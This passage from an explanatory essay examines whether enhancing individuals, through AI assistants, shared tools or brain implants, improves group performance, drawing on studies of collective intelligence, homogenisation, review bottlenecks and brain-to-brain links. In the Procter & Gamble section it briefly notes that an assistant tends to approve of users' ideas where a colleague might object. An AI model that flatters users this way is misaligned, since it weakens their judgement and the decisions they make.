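Despite this criticism, the simulations still show what can happen, and they are clearly relevant to enhancement. If enhancement improves people by teaching them all the same rule, the team becomes more like the clones. *Great minds think different*, a 2019 paper on gene editing, applies this point to biology, arguing that a group with varied ways of thinking is often better at complex problems than an equally large group of very bright people who think alike. If parents all selected the same mental traits for their children, they could therefore raise individual ability but make the group somewhat less capable.

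How much diversity matters also depends on the problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 simulation study, summarises earlier research as showing that diversity matters more when groups estimate quantities, and ability more when they face hard technical or mathematical problems. Even Page grants that if the best solver finds the best solution 99.9% of the time, a random team won't outperform a team of the best solvers. Diversity compensates for members' blind spots, so it helps less as an enhancement removes those blind spots.

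### The c factor

These models show what can happen to a group under stated assumptions. Psychologists have also tested directly whether groups with more intelligent members are more intelligent. They started from the well-known fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called factor analysis can summarise this tendency in a single number for each person, called general intelligence or g, which typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in test scores.

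In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They recruited 699 people for two studies. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, reaching a joint moral judgement, planning a shopping trip, typing a text together and finally playing checkers against a computer. In the other, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and ended with an architectural design problem.

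Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the study with 40 groups, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in that study and 44% in the larger one, about the same as for individuals. Woolley and colleagues called this factor c, for collective intelligence. A group's c score also predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52.

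Their most surprising result was how little c had to do with the intelligence of the members:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of the members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means the ability to judge what people are feeling from photographs of their eyes. Women scored higher on this test, which largely explained why groups with more women did better. Electronic badges recorded speaking turns in some of the groups, and groups where a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores. Satisfaction, motivation and group cohesion did not predict c.

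The architectural task offers the most direct comparison. When 63 people did it alone, the correlation between their intelligence and their results was 0.33. When groups did it, the correlation between the members' average intelligence and the group's result was only 0.18, too weak to be statistically significant. Groups seem to have lost some of the benefit of their members' intelligence.

These correlations are less decisive than they look. Squaring them shows that average intelligence accounts for about 2% of the variation in c, and social sensitivity for about 7%. Both shares are small, and the difference between them is modest. The samples were also small. The smaller study had only 40 groups, so its correlation of 0.27 between c and the best member's intelligence is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.54. The c score also reflected some tasks much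 more than others. It had a correlation of 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.38 with brainstorming.

Later researchers disagreed about both the factor and its cause. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the published evidence and argued that it gave only weak support for a general factor. Different causes can produce the same correlations. For example, if a few groups don't try, they'll do badly on everything, and the analysis will find a common factor that reflects effort more than ability.

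Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, accepted that groups differ in general ability but attributed the differences to their members. In their experiments, individual IQ explained most of the differences between groups, and they didn't find the expected benefits of even turn-taking or of having more women. Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled data from many studies and again found a general factor. They concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their paper isn't fully independent of the original study, since Woolley co-wrote it, but its much larger dataset makes the factor harder to dismiss as an accident of small samples.

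The choice of tasks is a promising explanation for the gap between these results. A group can solve a visual puzzle by letting its best member do it, so individual ability should matter a great deal, while shared typing or negotiation requires the members to coordinate. Imprecise tests can't account for the gap. Measurement errors weaken correlations, but if the tests of individuals and groups had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, correcting for them would raise Woolley's correlation of 0.15 only to about 0.23. Bates and Gupta found that individual IQ explains more than half of the variation, which requires a correlation above 0.7.

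The difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to improve groups by enhancing individuals. Suppose an enhancement raises everybody's IQ by 15 points, or one standard deviation among individuals. The average IQ of a three-person team varies less, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, so the same gain is 1.7 standard deviations among teams. If the correlation between a team's average IQ and its c score is 0.15, an average team's c score would rise by about 0.26 standard deviations, enough to overtake 60% of unenhanced teams. If the correlation is 0.71, the score would rise by 1.2 standard deviations, enough to overtake about 89%.

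This calculation assumes that the correlations are causal and that an enhancement works like a natural difference in IQ, but neither is certain. An AI assistant might improve a person's written work without changing how well they follow an argument in a meeting. It could also affect the factors that Woolley and colleagues emphasised, by drawing out quiet members or by giving the most talkative one even more to say. Woolley and colleagues thought it would be much easier to raise the intelligence of a group than of an individual, and suggested doing so with better electronic tools for collaboration. Engelbart had planned for such tools alongside tools for individuals.

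The c factor can't show whether groups are more than the sum of their members, though Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, take its weak correlation with individual intelligence as a sign that they are. It only ranks groups against each other. Even if every group did worse in meetings than its members would separately, some groups would still waste less time than others, and researchers could still find a c factor. To test whether groups do better than their members would separately, researchers would have to compare each group's output with what the same people produce alone.

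### Weak links

Although members' intelligence has a weak effect on small groups, it may have a very strong effect on whole countries, as the economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015). Within a country, people with higher test scores earn somewhat more, but countries with higher average scores are much richer than this difference in pay would suggest. Jones concludes that people's prosperity depends far more on their nation's average ability than on their own, because most of the benefit of being capable goes to others.

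Part of his explanation is the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although almost everything else on board was working. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and a mistake in any one of them spoils it. If worker i does their task correctly with probability qᵢ, and B is the output when nothing goes wrong, then expected output is

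Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Suppose eleven people each do one task and each succeeds 90% of the time. All eleven succeed only about 31% of the time. If one person improves to 95%, that rises to 33%, and if everyone does, it rises to 57%. Eleven separate gains of 1.7 percentage points would add up to 19 points, but improving everyone adds more than 25, because one person's improvement helps the group more when the others are more reliable. This is the best mechanism so far for a group gain that exceeds the sum of the separate gains, and it doesn't require members to be especially good at teamwork.

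Because of the same multiplication, a single weak member greatly lowers the team's chance of success. If one person succeeds only half the time, the team can't succeed more than half the time, however much the other ten improve. An enhancement that reaches only ten of the eleven members may therefore achieve much less than its users expect.

Shared errors make a vote less reliable, but they can help here. Suppose that all eleven members use the same tool, so they all succeed or all fail together, and that they succeed 90% of the time. The product then works 90% of the time instead of 31%. A common tool can therefore help a team when its members' work has to fit together, but hurt the same team when they are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, list correlated errors among the possible drawbacks of combining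 people with machines. Experiments are needed to measure how often AI tools cause them.

Real teams are less fragile than the model, because people check each other's work. If a colleague catches and corrects half of everyone's mistakes, each task's reliability rises from 90% to 95%, the same gain as from the enhancement. Some work also isn't a chain of dependent tasks. Jones allows for what he calls a foolproof sector, in which enough less skilled workers can replace a more skilled one, as when two slow house painters do the job of a fast one. He uses this to explain why pay differences are fairly small within a country but so large between countries.

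The main objection to Jones's argument is that correlations between countries don't show what causes what. Rich countries can afford better schools, food and healthcare, which help people do better on tests, so prosperity may raise scores at least as much as the reverse. Stable government and the rule of law could improve both. Many of the national averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples, which makes it hard to correct for these other causes. The O-ring model shows how high average ability could have large benefits for others, but its fit with the national pattern isn't evidence that this mechanism caused it.

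An experiment on augmented teams could avoid this problem. Researchers would assign people to teams at random and give an assistant to nobody in some teams, to one member in others, and to everyone in the rest. If a team's performance depends on its weakest member, equipping the last few members should add more than equipping the first few. If it depends mostly on the best member, equipping one person should produce nearly all of the gain.

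## What happens to a group when its members use AI tools?

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether individual gains from AI carry over to the group. The study tested individuals and teams at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, with and without AI.

### One person with AI and two without

Between May and July 2024, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as finding an idea for a new product or package. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant running on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing how they were produced. The table shows each group's average quality, in standard deviations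 above that of people working alone without AI, and how often its proposals scored in the top tenth.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, one person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average quality, pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a top-tenth proposal, one person | 5.8% | 7.7% | 1.9 points |
| Chance of a top-tenth proposal, pair | 9.5% | 15.0% | 5.5 points |

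One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, which is why the paper's title calls AI a teammate. The last column is more relevant to augmented groups. AI improved the average quality of a pair's work only 40% as much as it improved an individual's. This counts against the middle reading of the claim, that groups gain more than their members do separately. Even the weak reading, that augmented groups beat ordinary ones, gets only limited support, because if AI made no difference to pairs, chance alone would produce a gap this large between pairs with and without it about a quarter of the time.

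Individuals gained about 0.23 more than pairs, but a rough calculation from the published statistics gives that difference a margin of error of about 0.32. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether pairs really gained less.

If pairs did gain less, a likely reason is that the assistant supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed, and a pair already included that colleague. When people worked alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the individual gain came from AI providing what a teammate would have contributed, although they call the estimate indicative.

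Their separate results for experienced and inexperienced staff fit this explanation. Employees who seldom develop products gained almost nothing from working in pairs without AI (0.02), so the assistant had little benefit from teamwork to duplicate. The assistant improved their work by 0.32 when they were alone and by 0.31 in pairs. Employees who regularly develop products gained 0.31 from working in pairs without AI, and the assistant improved their work by 0.43 when they were alone but by only 0.09 in pairs. These subgroups are small, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

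A pair working with AI was about as likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth as two people working separately with AI. The pair's chance was 15.0%. Each individual's chance was 7.7%, so the chance that at least one of two would reach the top tenth is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. AI raised a pair's chance by 5.5 points, more than twice the 1.9-point gain for an individual, but neither gain is statistically significant. With two separate proposals, the company would also have to recognise the better one, and AI users did worst at choosing.

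Everyone in the experiment listed five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for random choice. The ideas that AI users picked were nevertheless better, because their ideas were better on average. *The Cybernetic Teammate* offers several possible reasons for the poorer choices. An assistant tends to approve of a user's ideas where a colleague might object, and people may find it harder to judge ideas they haven't fully thought through themselves.

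The participants worked remotely for a single day, mostly with people they didn't know well, and had little practice using AI. A team that has worked together for years might gain less, because its members already know how to use each other's expertise. It might also gain more, because they would argue with the assistant and with each other.

### Better ideas, less variety

Other researchers have studied whether large numbers of people who use the same AI separately produce results that are more alike, an effect known as homogenisation.

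Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most, while AI made little difference to the most creative.

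Doshi and Hauser also used software to represent each story's meaning as a list of numbers, and measured how similar it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports these results as rises of 10.7% and 8.9%. But those percentages are shares of the 8.1-point range between the most and least typical stories written without AI. The average story written without AI already scored about 90, so similarity rose by only about 1%.

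Wan and Kalman also list experiments on other tasks, including one by Chen and Chan on advertisements and one by Veselovsky and colleagues on summaries of scientific abstracts. In each, the individual results improved while the collection became more uniform:

| Study | Individual result with AI | Group result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, stories with up to five AI ideas | Novelty up 8.1%, usefulness up 9.0% | Similarity up 0.72 points out of 100 |
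| Chen and Chan, advertisements written by AI for the user | Better language and more effective advertisements | Similarity up 60% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries | 40.1% of the original keywords kept, up from 31.2% | Homogeneity score of 45.6%, up from 27.1% |

The size of the effect depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. Meincke and colleagues (2025) reported one of the most extreme results, from a toy-design task in which only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. The people using ChatGPT may still have produced many different ideas. If "unique" means that nobody else had a similar idea, a set of 100 ideas with six unique ones could contain anywhere from seven different ideas (if the other 94 were all alike) to 53 (if the other 94 came in pairs).

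Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in science. Researchers who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations, but the range of topics narrows. One plausible reason is that AI works best where a lot of data already exists, which draws researchers towards the same subjects. The difference in output is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, since productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AI. But the study does cover people who build on each other's work, unlike the story writers, who never read each other's stories.

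These findings don't directly show that groups perform worse. Similarity among stories doesn't harm someone who reads only one, and a narrower range of research topics might be an improvement if the neglected topics were unproductive. Variety helps a group when it has to choose among ideas, combine them or catch mistakes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that research and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble began to propose similar solutions when they used AI, which suggests that some variety disappeared. They argue that AI didn't homogenise the work, because the gap in quality between participants' best and worst ideas stayed about the same. But that gap doesn't measure how much the ideas differ in content. It could be just as wide if fifty people each listed the same five ideas, some good and some bad.

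### How variety falls as more people use the same AI

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens to a population's variety as the share of AI users grows. They measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If a share x of the population uses the AI, both pieces come from users with probability x², both from non-users with probability (1 − x)², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The variety of the whole collection is therefore

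V(x) = (1 − x)² × V₀ + x² × V₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D,

where V₀ is the variety among non-users, V₁ is the variety among users, and D is the average difference between a user's work and a non-user's.

In an extreme case, all AI users submit the same answer, while everyone else's answers are completely different from it and from each other. Then V₀ and D are both 1, V₁ is 0, and the formula reduces to 1 − x². When the first 10% of people adopt the AI, variety falls from 100% to 99%. When the last 10% adopt it, variety falls from 19% to zero. Average quality rises by the same amount with each new user. Early adopters therefore improve their own work while barely reducing the group's variety. Later adopters have the same personal reason to use the AI, but each of them reduces variety more. Doshi and Hauser likewise compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves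 and the group ends up worse off.

To see how far real use resembles this extreme, Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, with 50 answers per task for each way of working. One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested that an artist was erasing them from an illusion, that a huge cloud was blocking the view, or that aliens were draining their energy. Three of the AI's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark-matter organisms, and a living wave of dark matter. The uniformity came from the AI's own output. This agrees with a finding by Moon, Green and Kushlev, described in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), that essays by people added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

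Copying the AI's answer produced the largest gain in quality, saved the most effort and reduced variety the most. Variety fell less when people edited an AI draft or had the AI finish their own, but it was still lower than when they worked without AI. Having the AI finish a person's draft gave better results than editing the AI's draft, but saved hardly any time. A busy person therefore has good reasons to copy the AI's answer, even though copying reduces the group's variety the most.

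### Can a group keep its variety?

Wan and Kalman blamed the loss of variety on how researchers had used the AI. In the original story experiment, every request for an idea on a given topic used the same prompt. Wan and Kalman repeated one of these prompts 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then created ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each one. The average similarity was 87 between plots by the same persona and 83 between plots by different personas.

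Next, they recruited people to write stories with access to none, one or up to five of these plots, and analysed 97 stories. Stories by writers with access to AI plots were no more alike than stories by writers without access. In one analysis, stories by writers with access to one plot were slightly more varied, but a more cautious analysis didn't confirm this.

Wan and Kalman acknowledge that their experiment was small, but it was probably large enough to detect the earlier effect. They estimate that one AI plot lowered similarity by 0.49 points, with a margin of error of about 0.94, and Doshi and Hauser's rise of 0.87 lies outside that range. A bigger limitation is that Wan and Kalman compared their results with an experiment on other writers instead of running the uniform and varied prompts side by side. They also measured the stories' variety and wording but didn't have readers rate them,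 so the varied plots may have been less useful to the writers.

Another approach is to adapt the assistant to each user. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, had 331 people write a marketing campaign for an invented company that sold lab-grown meat. Some used a generic assistant, and others used one that had information about their personality, skills and way of working. Full personalisation improved the campaigns but didn't make them more distinct overall. They scored 52.3 on a measure of how far each campaign differed from the average, against 53.7 with the generic assistant.

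Among the best third of campaigns, personalisation did raise this score, by about 20 points. Kelley and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation can counteract homogenisation. But personalisation also affected which campaigns reached the best third, so the people being compared were no longer a random selection, and the difference could partly reflect who they were.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a broader set of remedies and found that two helped: mixing different models and personas, and dividing the work more finely, for example by having people supply the ideas and the AI write them up. Mixing models may have limited benefits, however, because earlier research they cite found that different models also tend to produce similar work. They also cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they stopped using AI.

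These remedies take little effort, but somebody has to choose them for the whole group. A team of eleven researchers could agree to write down their own ideas before opening the assistant, or to each give it different instructions. A member has little reason to do either alone, since the others get most of the benefit.

### The review bottleneck

A group can also lose its members' gains because somebody has to check their work. Software developers normally submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers whose number of pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline. If reviewers can handle only 100 requests a month and receive 209, the backlog grows by 109 every month.

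Most teams can do better than that by having some people write less and review more. To see how much better, suppose a change takes ten hours of work, six to write it and four to review, test and approve it. If a tool doubles the speed of writing, those six hours become three. The whole change then takes seven hours, and the team works 10/7, or 1.43, times as fast. In general, if a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the speed of the whole increases by a factor of

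S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Each further improvement in the tool adds less to the team's speed. If writing becomes four times as fast, the team works 1.82 times as fast, and if writing becomes eight times as fast, the team works 2.11 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the other four hours would remain, so no tool confined to writing can make the team more than 2.5 times as fast.

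Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

This is only an illustration, because the 180% is the highest figure, and more activity may not mean more progress. Developers who use AI might make more small changes that add little to the product. Alternatively, each release might contain more improvements than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. But downloads didn't rise to match, so users don't seem to have found the extra work especially valuable.

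Evidence from other kinds of work also suggests that individuals' gains only partly carry over to their organisations. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in studies that compared workplaces adopting AI outside an experiment. The review attributes the lower gains partly to the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, and notes that traditional companies often reorganise very little even when individuals become more productive. The choice of tasks may also contribute to the differences, since over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined ones.

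AI can also reduce the time a team spends on work other than coding. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe evidence that software developers with AI spend less time on project management and more on coding. If AI also halved the four hours of review, testing and approval in the example, a change would take five hours, the team would be twice as fast, and the ceiling of 2.5 would no longer apply.

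But faster review only helps if it still catches mistakes. A model may overlook errors in code it wrote itself, for the same reason it made them. AI users at Procter & Gamble were also worse at picking their best ideas, so human reviewers who rely on an assistant may become less careful judges. A team that uses AI to remove its review bottleneck can therefore release more work, but also more mistakes.

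### When individual gains reach the group

How much a group gains when AI tools improve its members' work depends mainly on how it combines that work. The simplest case is a group whose members work separately and whose results add up, like ten therapists who each treat their own patients. If an assistant lets each of them treat 20% more people equally well, the group also treats 20% more, and its gain is exactly the sum of the individual gains.

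A group that needs one excellent idea faces a trade-off between quality and variety. Suppose 100 people each have a different idea, and each idea independently has a 2% chance of being a breakthrough. The group then has an 87% chance of at least one breakthrough. Now suppose AI raises each idea's chance to 3%, but only 30 of the ideas are different. The group's chance falls to 60%. It would need at least 67 different ideas to beat the original 87%, so losing a third of the different ideas roughly cancels a 50% increase in each idea's chance. This is why it matters whether homogenisation is as slight as in the story experiment or as severe as in the toy-design task.

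When members have to work closely together, the gain from AI also depends on whether they still trust and understand each other, so a capable system can be less useful to a team than its performance alone would suggest. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which AI was better than people at a specific task, but teams that included it performed worse overall because of reduced trust and poor coordination. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew their partner was a bot.

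Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that teams benefit more from AI when they are larger and their members have greater cognitive ability and better relationships with one another. Among individuals doing simple tasks, by contrast, the least experienced tend to gain most. If both patterns hold, AI will make individuals more equal while increasing the differences between teams. The Procter & Gamble results don't fit this well, since the inexperienced pairs seemed to gain more than the experienced ones. But those pairs had only just met, so they had no working relationship that could have added to the benefit.

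## Can people be linked more closely, by software or through their brains?

Members of a group must share what they know before the group can use it, and they do this mostly by speaking, typing and reading. Some engineers want to replace these channels with direct connections to the brain, while others want to keep them and use software to decide who hears what.

### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, argues that the slow speed at which people can get information out of their heads holds them back. Engineers measure this speed in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A good home internet connection carries 100 million bits a second, while a person typing produces about ten. Musk hopes that a fast enough link between brain and computer would let people keep up with AI and eventually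 merge with it.

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that implants would carry 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years, far faster than anyone can type or speak. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he also applies the idea to communication between people, if both have implants. In 1993 Vinge had already suggested more direct links between brains and computers.

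If the eleven researchers could pass thoughts directly to one another, they could all contribute at once. In a one-hour meeting where they take turns speaking, each gets about five and a half minutes.

The argument depends on people having far more to express than their mouths and hands allow, and on others being able to take it in. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Boxuan Jiang (2026) points out that "bandwidth" can refer to three different quantities: how many signals a device records or stimulates, how many distinct brain states the software can tell apart, and how fast a person can choose, confirm and express something. The third is the one that matters for communication. Engineers can multiply the number of electrodes many times over and barely change how fast people decide what to say.

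### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that speed. They reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people do almost everything deliberate at about 10 bits a second. For each activity, they counted the outcomes a person could choose between and ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

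2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

By the same method, someone giving a presentation at the recommended 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second.

Blindfolded speedcubing shows that slow fingers don't explain the figure. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. In a recent record, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second, and then solved it in about seven seconds. If hands were the main obstacle, studying the cube should have been much quicker than turning it.

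Ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The activities that Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics, uses the same evidence to put the limit at less than 50. Both figures are tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit, nearly all of which the brain discards.

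Musk's million bits a second would therefore be 20,000 to 100,000 times faster than people deliberately do anything. According to Boxuan Jiang, Zheng and Meister half-jokingly suggest that typing through a very advanced Neuralink implant may be about as fast as a phone call. Scientific American reports that Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that one's mind can hold endless thoughts at once.

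The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025). Boxuan Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. But a million-bit link wouldn't be of much use in conversation unless that stream were thousands of times faster than anything people have been observed to do.

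People can also exchange a lot of information at a low rate. Two colleagues who share a language, a history and a project can settle a great deal in a few words, because each word draws on knowledge that both already have. A team can therefore communicate more effectively by building up shared knowledge, without a faster channel.

For a group, receiving is a bigger problem than sending. If all eleven researchers typed at once, at 10 bits a second each, each would receive 100 bits a second from the other ten but could read at most 45, even when not typing. If implants let everyone send faster, the backlog would grow faster.

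### Implants in late 2026

Today's implants are for people who can't use their hands or voices. Neuralink announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants. Hollie Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that by November it had more than 30, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental.

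Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own publications, gives communication rates for Neuralink users. For comparison, Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives results from a 2017 study of earlier implants, and Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a trial in which two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers. The last two rows come from Zheng and Meister.

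| Method | Rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier implants, three participants (2017) | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits/s |
| Neuralink, moving a cursor | 8–10 bits/s for several users, above 10 for one |
| Ordinary mouse, able-bodied user | 8–10 bits/s |
| Neuralink, typing with imagined fingers | Up to 40 words a minute |
| Typing trial, faster of two participants | 22 words a minute |
| Keyboard, advanced typist | 120 words a minute |
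| Speech, presentation pace | 160 words a minute |

The best Neuralink users can now control a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse. That speed is a major gain for someone who is paralysed, but it gives an able-bodied person no reason to have brain surgery.

Bit rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. At one bit per character, typing 40 words a minute is only 3.3 bits a second. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, and the same typing would count as nearly 16 bits a second. A company can therefore report a much higher rate without its users communicating any faster. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's own implant, on a benchmark the company designed. The benchmark measures how much information the device can transfer, which doesn't establish that a person could express 200 bits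 of meaning in a second.

### Linking brains directly

Experimenters have also sent information from one brain to another, though only in very small amounts.

In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) placed electrodes in the part of rats' brains that handles touch. The electrodes could record activity and deliver small electrical pulses. A computer connected the brains of three or four rats at a time into what the team called a Brainet.

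In one task, four rats received the same pattern of pulses, and the computer had to identify which of two patterns it was from their brain activity. The computer was right 74% of the time with all four rats and 61% with one. It pooled the rats' responses, giving the most weight to the neurons that best distinguished the patterns, but passed no signals between the rats. The gain therefore came from combining several imperfect signals, much as a group gains by voting.

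In a second task, information did pass between brains. The computer gave one of two patterns to the first rat, decoded it from that rat's brain activity and gave the matching pattern to a second rat. It then did the same from the second rat to a third, and from the third back to the first. The computer decoded the pattern correctly at all four steps 35% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance and 16% when a single rat did every step. That is about 77% accuracy per step for the three rats and 63% for the single rat. The relay shows that a signal can travel through several brains, but it wasn't a useful form of memory. The computer already had an answer after the first step and could have stored it, and each further step added a chance of error.

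The most striking claim was that three rats could forecast the weather, but the experimenters supplied the forecasting rule and the computer applied it. The rats only had to respond differently to two patterns of pulses. One rat received a pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and two received a pattern for air pressure. The computer decoded their responses and combined them using the rule that rain becomes more likely when temperature rises and pressure falls. It then gave all three rats a pattern that stood for the answer and decoded their activity again. The whole sequence was correct 41% of the time, compared with 17% in sessions without stimulation.

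The best-known experiment with people is BrainNet. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, arranged 15 people in five groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. Two members of each group, the Senders, could see whether a falling block needed turning to fill a gap. The third, the Receiver, had to decide whether to turn it but couldn't see the gap. Nobody needed surgery, and each round had three steps:

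1. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, which flashed at different rates and stood for "rotate" and "do not rotate". Electrodes on the scalp detected which rhythm was stronger in the Sender's brain.
2. A magnetic coil sent two pulses to the visual area of the Receiver's brain, one for each Sender. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate". A weak one produced no flash.
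3. The Receiver made a decision by looking at one of two flashing lights, as the Senders had.

The Senders then saw the result, and the group could correct a mistake in a second round. On average, the groups placed 13 of 16 blocks correctly (81.25%), compared with 50% for guessing.

The software also made one randomly chosen Sender unreliable by forcing that person's message to be wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. The Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other Sender, using only the flashes and the results of each trial. This ability is useful to any group because it can follow its most accurate member only if it knows who that is.

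Each message could carry at most one bit, and errors reduced this further. Mutual information, which measures how much the Receiver's decision reveals about a Sender's, was 0.336 bits per round for the reliable Sender and 0.051 for the unreliable one. For safety, the two magnetic pulses had to be eight seconds apart. Even if a round had lasted only those eight seconds, the Receiver would have gained roughly 0.05 bits a second, over 250 times less than from listening to someone speak.

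Ordinary speech would almost certainly have worked better. Jiang and colleagues kept the players in separate rooms and didn't test a spoken version, but a Sender with a telephone could have said "rotate" in under a second. A lamp on the Receiver's desk would have worked too. The flash meant "rotate" only because the players had agreed on a code, so the interface delivered a signal in a new way but didn't make its meaning easier to share.

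Other researchers combine signals from several brains without sending anything back. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, had two or three monkeys move a virtual arm together, for example with one controlling its horizontal position and another its vertical position. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar experiment with people that pooled their brain signals to improve performance on a task that involved moving the eyes or reaching. The participants did the task on different days, so they couldn't have influenced one another. Such pooling may cancel out some of the noise in each person's signal, but the members can't explain a mistake or build on one another's ideas.

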